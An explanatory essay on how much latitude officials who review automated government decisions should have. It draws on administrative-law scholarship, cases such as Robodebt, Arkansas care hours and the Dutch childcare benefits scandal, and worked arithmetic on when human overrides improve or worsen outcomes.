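# Calibrating the discretion of officials who supervise automated decision systems: latitude, rules and accountability

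## Officials, rules and the systems they supervise

Governments use automated systems to help decide who receives a benefit, who waits for trial in jail, who gets a visa and which families a child protection agency investigates. These systems give an official an output, which may be a score, a recommendation or a draft decision. The reviewer is the official who checks that output and has the power to change it. Most reviewers are frontline officials, public employees who decide individual cases, such as caseworkers, judges and visa officers. The rules they work under leave them some freedom to depart from what the system proposes. The question of how much freedom officials should have predates these systems, and scholars of public administration have argued about it for more than half a century.

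### One request for money

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. A new claimant who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for an advance on it and repay the money later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Fraudsters target these advances, and the department uses a machine learning model to pick out risky requests.

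The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes how the department screens requests for advances. When a request arrives, the model uses the claim data to calculate a probability of fraud. If the score is high, a DWP employee reviews all the available information and approves or declines the advance before any money is paid. The employee does not see the score or learn that a model picked the case, because the department mixes in requests from a randomly chosen control group. A claimant who is refused can appeal or ask again, and the underlying benefit claim does not automatically fail. The employee's finding then goes back into the model as data about what fraud looks like, as a diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows.

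The reviewer can therefore act only after the model has flagged a request and before payment. The DWP describes the human decision as the ultimate safeguard, which is true of refusals made by this route. But the department also refers to requests that it approves automatically, which no official considers.

The DWP also uses reviewers' decisions to measure how well its model detects fraud. Its fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model finds fraud risk about three times as well as random selection, and it counts a referral as correct when the official declines payment. A mistaken refusal that nobody appeals therefore counts as correct. The assessment also found that the model flagged some age groups more often than the comparison group, even though officials confirmed fraud less often in those referrals. The department said it would retrain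 the model.

### Why rulebooks do not remove discretion

Before the model was introduced, every claimant had to attend an appointment where staff verified their circumstances and only then paid an advance. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky called such frontline staff "street-level bureaucrats". They include teachers, police officers, judges and welfare workers, who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. Lipsky argued that their combined routines and shortcuts effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature wrote.

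Lipsky thought a better rulebook would not solve the problem of discretion. Some situations are too complicated for rules written in advance, such as the many hostile encounters in which a police officer may have to intervene. Others call for a response to the person. People want even-handed sentencing, but they also want a judge to notice what is unusual about an offence. More rules also do not reliably reduce discretion. The regulations of most American welfare departments were so extensive and changed so often that staff could apply only the basic ones consistently, and choosing which rules to enforce is itself an exercise of discretion.

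Working conditions also create discretion. Frontline agencies rarely have enough staff or time, and extra capacity attracts extra demand. Legal services lawyers with 80 to 100 clients might be working actively on a dozen cases. An observer in one court found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less. Agencies' goals also conflict. A welfare office, for example, has to help applicants and also keep out cheats, which makes it hard for a manager to show that a particular decision was bad. Officials cope by sorting people into types and rationing their attention. Chang and Brewer (2022) stress that Lipsky traced discretion to this coping, not to officials' own values and preferences.

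He did not think the account applied to every public job. An officer who processes gun permits has little discretion, and lawyers with four or five cases at a time would behave differently from lawyers with a hundred. He also wrote that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". One agency in the Netherlands was already well on the way to doing so.

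### From the street to the system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the Dutch student grant agency through three stages. The agency began as a street-level bureaucracy, in which officials judged whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough. They knew most of the applicants and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They also gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

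The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating each step required it to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little except accept or reject the decisions the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. The officials were still formally responsible, but in practice they "merely pressed a button". Under a 1986 law, clerks typed in the forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. A decade later the agency began to let applicants enter their own data, and the clerks began to disappear too. The final stage is the system-level bureaucracy, in which no official handles an ordinary case and staff instead build software, manage production, or deal with questions and complaints.

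Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion survives all this but moves to the designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a statute into code. They have to choose definitions and decide what vague terms mean. The grant agency's software, for example, applied one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court rejected. A designer's misreading affects everyone to whom the rule applies, not just one caseworker's clients.

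*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) returns to the argument and adds data analysts, who look for the patterns that mark a case as risky. It also notes that ministers and senior managers still have to approve what the engineers propose, and it limits the claim to large agencies that make routine decisions, excluding police forces, schools, courts and social work. That boundary is not fixed. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) studies Trelleborg, an industrial town of around 45,000 people and the first Swedish municipality to automate decisions on social assistance.

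Other scholars doubt that discretion leaves the front line so completely. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state monopoly. Its factories had strict rules, but maintenance workers held unusual power because machines broke down unpredictably and only they could repair them. On this view, discretion accumulates wherever the rules leave uncertainty. In an automated agency, that includes both the design office and the staff who handle unusual cases. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) likewise argues that AI redistributes discretion across levels of government rather than simply reducing it. This is probably the more useful picture for agencies where a person still signs off on decisions.

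In a note, Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson showing that expert systems greatly improved the legal quality of decisions when they supported the whole decision. Most errors arose where the software gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily, a tendency known as automation bias. Bovens and Zouridis inferred that the screen-level bureaucracy, in which a person and a machine share the decision, might be the worst of their three types of bureaucracy.

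### Where the reviewer stands

An agency can place its reviewers at different points in the process, and the choice determines which errors they have any chance of catching.

| Position | When the official acts | Errors out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each case | Before any decision takes effect | None in principle; in practice, those that take longer to find than the caseload allows |
| Watching for exceptions | When the system sets a case aside | Errors in the cases that the system lets through |
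| Sampling finished decisions | Afterwards, on a selection of cases | Errors outside the sample, and harm already done |
| Hearing appeals | After someone objects | Errors that nobody notices or contests |

The Dutch grant officials of the early 1980s approved each case, whereas the DWP employee who receives flagged requests and the officials in two Dutch agencies described by Zouridis and colleagues handle exceptions. In 2014 the computer decided 77 percent of child benefit applications. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the system had flagged a fraud risk or because the case had an international element and the database lacked the information. For income tax, the computer decided about 90 percent of 11 million annual returns. This arrangement saves a great deal of labour, but the people who write the selection rules also determine which cases the reviewer sees.

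Sampling works best against errors that repeat, since a few files can expose a fault present in thousands. Officials can also check sample outputs before decisions become final, as caseworkers in American benefits systems have often done, according to *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026).

Dutch speeding fines show a weakness of relying on appeals. Since 1990, cameras have recorded number plates and a central agency's computers have issued the fines. No official considers the circumstances unless the driver appeals to the public prosecutor, and Bovens and Zouridis report that few drivers do. Appeals also miss errors in people's favour, because someone who has received too much money has no reason to complain.

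### What kind of error to look for

The reviewer's task also depends on how the system produces its output. Rystrøm and colleagues sort public-sector systems into five classes. For someone who checks outputs, the main differences are between fixed-rule software, statistical risk scores and language models.

Programmers write the rules of fixed-rule software by hand, and the same facts always give the same result. Florida, Texas and California have used such software to determine eligibility for benefits. When these systems failed, the cause was typically a rule that someone had coded incorrectly, or a policy that the code distorted. A correctly coded rule can also give the wrong result. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine one that declines benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months, which might catch women on maternity leave. So the reviewer has to compare the code's result with the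 statute, ask whether the drafters foresaw the case, and check the input data. The reviewer has reason to doubt data that came from another agency, since Zouridis and colleagues found that Dutch agencies mostly took over each other's records without checking their substance.

A statistical risk score is based on how past cases with similar recorded features turned out. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a fairly simple formula whose weights an expert can read; more complex models are harder to inspect this way. Even when the code has no faults, scores that are accurate over thousands of families can be wrong about the one an official is reviewing. It is therefore useful for the reviewer to look for information in the file or interview that the model didn't have. Agencies also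 have to ask whether the historical records carried old inequalities into the score, which a reviewer can hardly see from a single case.

Language models can summarise a file or draft a letter, but their mistakes read as smoothly as the rest of the text. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which advised business owners on regulations, wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A model's explanation of its output is a poor check because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, it need not reflect the basis of that output. The reviewer has to compare each statement with the file and the law. Omissions are harder to catch, since nothing in a summary shows what it left out. Some newer systems, which the same researchers call agentic, carry out a series of steps on their own, so someone has to supervise the actions as they happen as well as the result.

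### Latitude and its two failures

The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, whom Goldsmith and Yang cite, wrote in 1969 that officials have discretion when the limits on their power leave them free to choose among actions or to do nothing. For a reviewer, discretion has a slightly narrower meaning, the freedom to choose among lawful decisions in a case. Latitude is the range of departures from a system's output that the agency allows. The two can differ, as when a statute leaves an official free to grant or refuse but the agency's instructions forbid any departure from the score without a supervisor's consent.

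An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The term fits best where the reviewer can see the recommendation. A DWP employee who approves a flagged advance, for example, goes against the model without knowing it. Calibrating discretion means setting reviewers' latitude based on evidence about whose departures improve decisions, and where.

Latitude can fail because officials don't use it, or because they use it and make decisions worse. The Dutch officials who pressed the button had the authority to reject the computer's proposal, but students got no protection from this if the officials never used it. When a reviewer lets a wrong output stand, the error is called a miss. Overriding a correct output is a false override, such as when an official cuts a correctly calculated grant because the applicant can sew.

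Some invented figures show how the two combine. A system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. One reviewer never overrides the system and leaves all 100 errors. A second overrides 150 times, correcting 50 wrong outputs but spoiling 100 right ones, which leaves 150 errors. A third overrides 40 times, correcting 30 wrong outputs and spoiling 10 right ones, which leaves 80. Giving the second reviewer wider latitude would probably do harm, and giving it to the first would change nothing.

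## When to write a rule and when to leave a judgement call

An agency sets much of a reviewer's latitude when it decides which questions to settle in advance. It can write a rule, which fixes the result once stated facts are present, or a standard, which uses a broad term such as "reasonable" and leaves the reviewer to judge how it applies. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives the example of a traffic officer. If the officer may ticket only drivers who exceed 55 miles an hour, the officer just has to establish how fast the car was going. If the instruction is to "ensure safe driving", the officer also has to decide what safe driving is.

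### How rules misfire

Schauer treats a rule as a generalisation that serves some purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. But some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and many adults drive badly, so the limit excludes some responsible drivers and admits some irresponsible ones. Lawyers call these faults over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Even a rule that fits its purpose today may fail to serve it in circumstances its drafters could not have imagined.

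In Schauer's sense, an official follows an age limit as a rule only if they apply it even where it plainly defeats its own purpose. An official who asks each time whether the particular teenager is responsible is treating the limit as a rule of thumb. By the same test, a system's recommendation is advice if reviewers may override it whenever they disagree, and it operates as a rule if they may never override it.

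Most agencies want something between fixed rules and case-by-case judgement. Schauer calls one version of this rule-sensitive particularism: the official looks for the best decision in each case but counts the value of having a rule among the reasons. A reviewer who worked this way would override a risk score when the file showed a clear mistake but let it stand when the case was merely arguable, because treating people alike also has value. Schauer places these approaches on a continuum, so an agency can choose how readily its reviewers should override an output.

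It may also matter whether an official departs from a rule by relaxing it or by extending it. A restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign can readily admit a well-behaved guide dog. Using the sign to exclude bears and pigs seems a larger assertion of power, since nobody announced that rule. Schauer warns that this depends on whether one worries more about officials using power wrongly or wrongly failing to use it. For reviewers, the distinction may justify more latitude to waive a penalty than to impose one that the system did not recommend. This asymmetry works less well in child protection, where sparing a parent an investigation can leave a child in danger.

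### Two meanings of discretion

An instruction can require judgement without leaving the official free to choose. Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, imagined a sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant needs judgement, because experience is hard to rank, but can still choose the wrong men. Dworkin called this discretion in a weak sense. If the order is to take any five men, the sergeant has discretion in a strong sense, because the order sets no standard that decides which five to take. People could still criticise the choice as stupid or spiteful, but not as the wrong five. Dworkin also used the weak sense for the power to make a decision that nobody can reverse, such as a referee's.

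The instruction "Override the score if the family's circumstances have changed since the data were collected" gives a reviewer weak discretion, and a supervisor can check whether the circumstances had changed. "Use your professional judgement" gives reviewers something much closer to strong discretion, so an agency that writes this instruction cannot fairly judge their overrides as though it had written the first.

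Agencies are not always free to choose a strict rule over a judgement call. CLIC's *Fetter of discretion*, a Hong Kong legal guide, explains that where a legislature has given an official discretion, a court can quash a decision that rigidly applies a blanket policy. The objection is that the policy settles the outcome regardless of the facts, so the official never exercises the discretion.

### Confining, structuring and checking

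In his 1969 book *Discretionary Justice*, Kenneth Culp Davis wanted governments to reduce the injustice that comes from discretionary power by abolishing the discretion officials do not need and confining, structuring and checking the rest. Confining discretion means setting its outer limits, mainly by making rules. Structuring it means governing how officials use their freedom within those limits, mainly through openness, such as publishing policies and giving reasons. Checking it means having someone else supervise and review the decision. An agency that caps overrides is confining its reviewers' discretion, and one that makes them choose from listed reasons is largely structuring it.

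Remington's review of the book, also titled *Discretionary Justice*, applied the scheme to the police of Madison, Wisconsin. In the spring of 1969, officers let students hold a dance on Gilman Street and redirected the traffic. Soon afterwards, the police tried to stop a dance on West Mifflin Street because a city ordinance prohibited it, and a three-day riot followed. It never became clear whether an inspector, the chief or the mayor had made the decision, or whether anyone had. The students also knew that the city closed streets in richer districts for soap box derbies.

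Remington suggested that under Davis's approach, the city council would write criteria for enforcing such an ordinance. The police would announce their policy, explain it and invite debate, and the mayor and council might review it. The police would still have had discretion over the dance, but the students would have known who was exercising it and why.

Remington disagreed with Davis about how far to push towards rules. Davis thought the best solution was for legislatures to answer the major questions precisely. Remington replied that legislatures sometimes draft laws broadly on purpose. For example, they write gambling laws wide enough to leave commercial gamblers no loopholes, and expect the police to leave social games alone. An automated system that applies such a statute as written will enforce it against people the legislature meant to spare.

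Davis said he wanted the optimum degree of control for each power, not the maximum. In *Culp*, another review of the book, the sociologist Reiss (1970) objected that Davis never explained how to find it. Davis believed that the greatest injustice occurs where officials have little guidance, and that they seldom err by being too rigid. But he offered no before-and-after studies to show that tighter control made decisions fairer. Reiss added that rules can themselves produce injustice, and that adding detail gives officials more rules to choose from, much as Lipsky later found in American welfare offices. The objection still stands, but agencies with automated systems are better placed to answer it than Davis was, because software can record every recommendation and every departure from it.

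### When a rule pays for itself

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, supplied part of what Davis had left out by comparing the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create because drafters have to work out the answers beforehand, while standards tend to cost more to apply because citizens and officials have to work out the answers themselves. The choice therefore depends heavily on the number of cases. Few agencies would write a detailed rule for a situation that arises twice a year, or want officials to reason from first principles about a million identical claims.

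Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs 200,000 euros more to draft than a standard. It saves 30 euros in staff time per case, but because it fits some people badly, it also does an average of 10 euros more harm per case. The net gain is 20 euros per case, so the rule breaks even after 200,000 ÷ 20 = 10,000 cases. An agency with 4,000 cases would lose 120,000 euros by writing the rule, while one with 50,000 cases would gain 800,000 euros.

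However, the average loss of 10 euros may be very unevenly spread. Perhaps 99 people in 100 lose nothing and the hundredth loses 1,000 euros, which could be the rent. At the break-even point of 10,000 cases, the rule would then have cost 100 people 1,000 euros each. The total is the same as if everyone had lost 10 euros, but few people would find the two outcomes equally acceptable.

An agency can do better by keeping the rule and leaving its exceptions to officials' judgement. Suppose it applies the rule to 95 percent of cases and has officials judge the other 5 percent individually. Out of 10,000 cases, officials would judge 500, and the agency would forgo 500 × 30 = 15,000 euros of savings. If those 500 include 80 of the 100 people whom the rule would harm, and the officials decide correctly, they prevent 80,000 euros of harm. The mixed arrangement is then 65,000 euros better than the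 rule alone, and it breaks even after about 7,500 cases instead of 10,000.

But the benefit depends on which 500 cases reach an official. If the agency picked them at random, they would include only about five of the people at risk, and the officials would prevent 5,000 euros of harm at a cost of 15,000. The agency needs a way to identify the right cases, such as a request from the claimant, an odd combination of facts, or a referral from a caseworker who has met the person.

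Kaplow also separates the timing of a decision from its level of detail, so a rule can be elaborate and a standard can be simple. An agency whose rule fits badly can therefore write a more detailed one, as the restaurant would by adding "except guide dogs" to its sign. This is often the better remedy when an exception is common and foreseeable, and it leaves judgement for the cases that nobody can list. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to them. An agency loses that advantage if it puts the rule in software that neither claimants nor officials can read.

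### Why software hardens a rule

A waiter can see that a "no dogs" sign was not meant to exclude guide dogs, whereas conventional software has only the categories its designers gave it. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, argue that the important difference is timing. An official who meets a new kind of case can use it to work out what the policy means before deciding. An algorithm applies the boundary it already has, and changes only if someone notices the mistake and its developers correct it, by which time the decision may have taken effect.

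Their example comes from Facebook, which banned nudity. In 2008, mothers protested because the company had removed their breastfeeding photographs, and it made an exception. Its moderators then had to decide whether a picture showed breastfeeding if the baby was not eating, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. They argued about each kind of picture and settled the boundary as they went. The algorithms that Facebook later used to detect nudity sorted such pictures by a boundary fixed in training.

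An agency could solve part of this problem by having the software refer only its low-confidence cases to an official. But Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that an algorithm can have high confidence in its decision on a case unlike anything in its training data, so the software would not refer that case.

The contrast overstates how much some officials refine their criteria. The Dutch clerks who pressed a button to accept each computer-proposed grant did not refine theirs. The contrast also fits classifiers and hand-written code better than it fits newer systems. A language model that receives both the policy and the file can reason about an unforeseen circumstance before it answers. But its reasoning in one case may not affect the next unless the agency records it and turns it into guidance.

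Even a strict formula can leave room for judgement about the facts that go into it. McCann, in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, observes that Canada's income tax law of 1917 used formulae but left the minister to settle a "reasonable allowance" for depreciation. The person who enters the facts in an automated system may therefore have more influence than the person who reviews the result.

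### Individual justice and its price

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns gives a reason for human judgement other than the costs and errors discussed so far. The reason is individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A statistical model cannot do this because it works by generalising, and more data only makes the generalisation finer. Binns argues that only a person can weigh a circumstance that nobody thought to record. A reviewer may therefore have a role even where the model is more accurate on average.

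One reply is that officials generalise too, as Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats did, and as the Dutch grant officials did when they gave girls less money. Officials also differ in their judgement, so two applicants with the same facts can get different answers from different officials, and neither may ever find out.

Exceptions can also be unequal because they tend to go to people who ask. Alkhatib and Bernstein note that women are less likely to ask for exceptions, so a teacher who waives a course requirement for any student who requests it may end up favouring men. An agency has the same problem if it relies on claimants to point out when its rule fits their case badly.

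Binns recognises that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and there is probably no general way to settle the conflict. The case for judgement is strongest where people's needs differ in ways that a form captures poorly, as with care for a disabled person. It is weaker where the law makes only a few recorded facts relevant, such as age and income. Structuring discretion, as Davis proposes, helps somewhat in either situation, because officials who have to give reasons and look at earlier decisions are less likely to treat like cases differently without noticing.

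### Arkansas: a formula in place of nurses

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people on low incomes to live at home. Until the end of 2015, a nurse visited each person and used professional judgement to set the weekly hours of care. From January 2016, the nurse still visited and asked a long list of questions, but a formula used the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, and the group determined the hours. Nurses now used judgement only in recording the answers. The state's Department of Human Services, which made the change, defended it as a remedy for inconsistency between nurses.

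Some people with severe disabilities lost many hours of care. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that care for Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, fell from 56 hours a week to 32. He also reported that the software had handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which produced incorrect hours for hundreds of people. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using the formula on the plaintiffs, who argued that the department had adopted it without the public notice required by state law.

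More latitude for the nurses would probably have prevented much of this harm. They were in the room, could see what the person needed, and until recently had made the decision themselves. This is close to the mixed arrangement in the worked example, where someone is well placed to spot cases the formula fits badly. But nurses correcting results one at a time might have taken a long time to discover that the software was mishandling a whole diagnosis. Proper public notice would have let patients and their lawyers question the formula before it cut anyone's care, which is what Davis hoped open rule-making would achieve.

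### Robodebt: a rule without a legal basis

Australia's income support depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared the earnings people had declared with annual figures from the tax office. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the Department of Human Services could spread the annual income evenly over the year and treat the result as fortnightly earnings.

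A person might earn 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year and then properly claim benefit for the second half. Averaging that income over the year's 26 fortnights gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the calculation shows 1,000 dollars of undeclared earnings in each of the 13 fortnights when the person earned nothing.

Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies and could ask an employer for pay records. The department designed the automated scheme to avoid that work and left people to find old payslips themselves. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised as early as 2014 that averaging did not comply with the legislation.

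Letting officials waive doubtful debts would have spared some people, but it would not have fixed the scheme, because the fault lay in the rule that the department applied to everyone. Before the online system opened, staff applied the averaging themselves, and their involvement did not protect people because their instructions contained the same mistake. The remedy was to stop using averaged income as proof of a debt, which the government did in November 2019. In Schauer's terms, an over-inclusive rule is valid but catches some people it should not. Robodebt hardly fits that description, because its rule had no legal basis even where the sum was correct.

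The US state of Michigan went further in removing officials. *More than a digital system* (Giest and Klievink, 2022) describes MiDAS, software that checked unemployment claims for fraud. It found people guilty by default if they did not answer an online questionnaire within ten days, or if it classed their answers as unsatisfactory. Accusations rose fivefold, to roughly 48,000. The state had meanwhile let go about a third of the agency's staff who dealt directly with the public, so it would have had to hire more officials before it could give them latitude.

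### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. After a large fraud involving another benefit, ministers and senior managers pressed it to find cheats. A parent who could not produce a receipt for a small amount might have to repay the entire allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as potential fraudsters, and some lost their homes or jobs. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

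In this case the officials formally had latitude, but they felt that they had very little in practice. Giest and Klievink studied the transcripts of hearings that the Dutch parliament held under oath in 2020 and a report by the data protection authority. The agency used a model, trained on correct and incorrect applications, to score the risk in each application, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones. They were allowed to conclude that a parent had made an innocent mistake, but the system's results outweighed their own impressions of a case.

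Giest and Klievink's account suggests several reasons. The officials had no access to the factors behind a score, so they could not tell what they were supposed to check. Being selected also did not mean that an application was especially suspicious, because the model picked the 100 with the highest scores and would have done so even if every parent in the country had been honest. Officials nevertheless began to treat the people it picked as likely fraudsters and left them to prove otherwise. Managers rewarded staff for detecting fraud, which discouraged anyone from questioning the results. Managers also assumed that the fraud team and the team that decided on allowances worked separately, and did not notice how much the scores had come to influence both. A former director-general testified that staff had been "pressed into the straitjacket of those systems and structures".

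For years the tax administration also read the statute as requiring it to reclaim the whole allowance when a parent had failed to pay or prove part of the costs, and the country's highest administrative court agreed. Even an official who was sure a parent had been honest would have had to demand the money. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the agency could weigh the consequences and reclaim a smaller amount. The words of the statute had not changed, so the agency and the court had for years denied officials latitude that the law allowed. A parliamentary inquiry, in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax administration.

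In 2020 parliament added hardship provisions to the benefits legislation, which allow the authorities to relax its requirements where strict application would be seriously unfair. The provisions leave exceptional cases to judgement, an approach the break-even example supports. If they had existed ten years earlier, an official who recognised an honest mistake would have had a lawful way to act on it. But officials who could not see why the model had chosen a family, and whose managers wanted fraud cases, would seldom have been able to recognise one.

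## Measuring whether overrides help

The Dutch hardship provisions rest on the assumption that officials who depart from the usual result will generally make better decisions. An agency can test that assumption on its own reviewers. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. For decisions with two possible answers, such as grant or refuse, an agency can start checking for that impact with simple arithmetic.

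### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Out of all decisions, the reviewer corrects a fraction *e* × *h* and spoils a fraction (1 − *e*) × *f*. If all errors cost the same, review helps only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Most systems are right far more often than they are wrong, so the rate at which officials override right decisions (*f*) applies to many more cases than the rate at which they correct wrong ones (*h*). A small rise in *f* can therefore cancel the benefit of a large rise in *h*.

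In this invented example, a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 800 (8 percent) wrong and 9,200 right. Reviewer A corrects 60 percent of the wrong outputs and overrides 2 percent of the right ones. Reviewer B has an identical caseload and overrides just as often, but only 240 of B's overrides are right. The last column shows A's results after the developers cut the system's error rate to 1 percent.

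| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer A, improved system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's errors | 800 | 800 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 480 | 240 | 60 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 184 | 424 | 198 |
| Total overrides | 664 | 664 | 258 |
| Override precision | 72% | 36% | 23% |
| Errors after review | 504 | 984 | 238 |

A removes 296 errors and B adds 184, yet both have an override rate of 6.6 percent, so a manager who watched only that rate could not tell them apart. Override precision, the share of overrides that replace a wrong output with a right decision, distinguishes them. When all errors cost the same, review helps if precision is above 50 percent and does harm if it is below. But precision doesn't measure missed errors. Someone who overrides once a year, correctly, has a precision of 100 percent and leaves almost every error in place, so the agency also needs to know *h*.

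### When the system improves

With the improved system, A still corrects 60 percent of the errors and spoils 2 percent of the right outputs, but A's review now raises the number of errors from 100 to 238, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right outputs to spoil. Rearranging the inequality shows that review helps only if *e* is greater than *f* ÷ (*h* + *f*), which for A is about 3.2 percent. An agency therefore has to reset its reviewers' latitude when the system changes, and may need to widen it if the system starts to make more mistakes.

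Signal detection theory, a psychological theory of how people distinguish signals from noise, helps explain what A should do differently. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who supervise AI. The theory separates sensitivity, how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, how readily they object. Reviewers can raise *h* by objecting more often, but this also raises *f*. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not show how much evidence people require before they decide.

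*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for how strong a reviewer's evidence should be before an override. If a wrong override and a missed error are equally bad, the evidence should be at least (1 − *e*) ÷ *e* times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right. That ratio is 11.5 for the original system and 99 for the improved one, so A should now require evidence more than eight times as strong. If A did this without losing any sensitivity, the theory's standard bell-curve model predicts about 28 overrides, 20 of them right, which would reduce errors from 100 to about 88. That is a small improvement for 10,000 reviews, and the agency might reasonably decide to use A's time elsewhere.

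### When one kind of error is worse

Few agencies think all errors are equally bad. If a miss costs *M* and a false override costs *F*, review helps only if

*e* × *h* × *M* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *F*

This amounts to requiring an override precision above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

In a yes-or-no decision, the harm done by each kind of error depends on the direction of the override. When the system refuses a benefit and the reviewer may grant it, a miss is a wrongful refusal and a false override is a wrongful payment. When the system grants and the reviewer may refuse, the two are reversed. Suppose an agency considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful payment. Turning refusals into grants is then worthwhile if more than one override in four is right, but turning grants into refusals requires more than three in four to be right. Even Reviewer B, with a precision of 36 percent, would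 do more good than harm if all of B's overrides were grants.

An agency should therefore calculate *e*, *h* and *f* separately for each kind of output, and it may want to allow more latitude for overrides in one direction than in the other. This is a quantitative version of Schauer's point that relaxing a rule and extending it can call for different treatment.

People will disagree about the ratio, so Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, calculate the range of ratios over which the evidence favours one way of deciding over another. An agency could publish such a range and let ministers answer for the value they choose. The agency should also count the cost of reviewers' time. If each review costs 5 euros, Reviewer A's work on the original system costs 50,000 euros and removes 296 errors, or about 170 euros per error.

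### Outcomes that nobody sees

To calculate *h* and *f*, an agency has to know which outputs were wrong. If a benefit depends on age and income, an auditor can often find this out by redoing the calculation. Checking outputs is much harder when the system predicts what someone will do. A court later learns whether a defendant released before trial came back and whether the police arrested them again, but nobody ever learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

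When a judge detains someone against the system's advice, the decision can never be proved wrong, because no one sees what that person would have done if released. A mistaken release against its advice may come to light within a week, so harsh overrides look safer than they are. The DWP's fairness assessment had a similar weakness because it treated every refusal as correct.

Looking only at released people does not solve the problem, because judges chose whom to release, perhaps for reasons the data do not record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the data may then narrow the answer only to a range. Researchers can get a single figure by assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, chance determined whose outcomes were observed. But this assumes that judges did not act on private information, and such information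 is the main reason for allowing overrides.

Estimates of whether overrides help can span too wide a range to be useful. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendations. It calculated the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, first assuming that none of the detained defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if released, and then assuming that all of them would have. Under these assumptions, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

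### Planting cases with known answers

An agency can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by giving reviewers test cases whose answers it already knows. Airports have done this for years, using software that projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). The scores helped predict which officers would catch testers carrying real prohibited items, which is good evidence that they measure a real skill.

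Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 test images per officer, meaning that 70 percent of the variation between officers' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. Reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400 images, by the formula they used.

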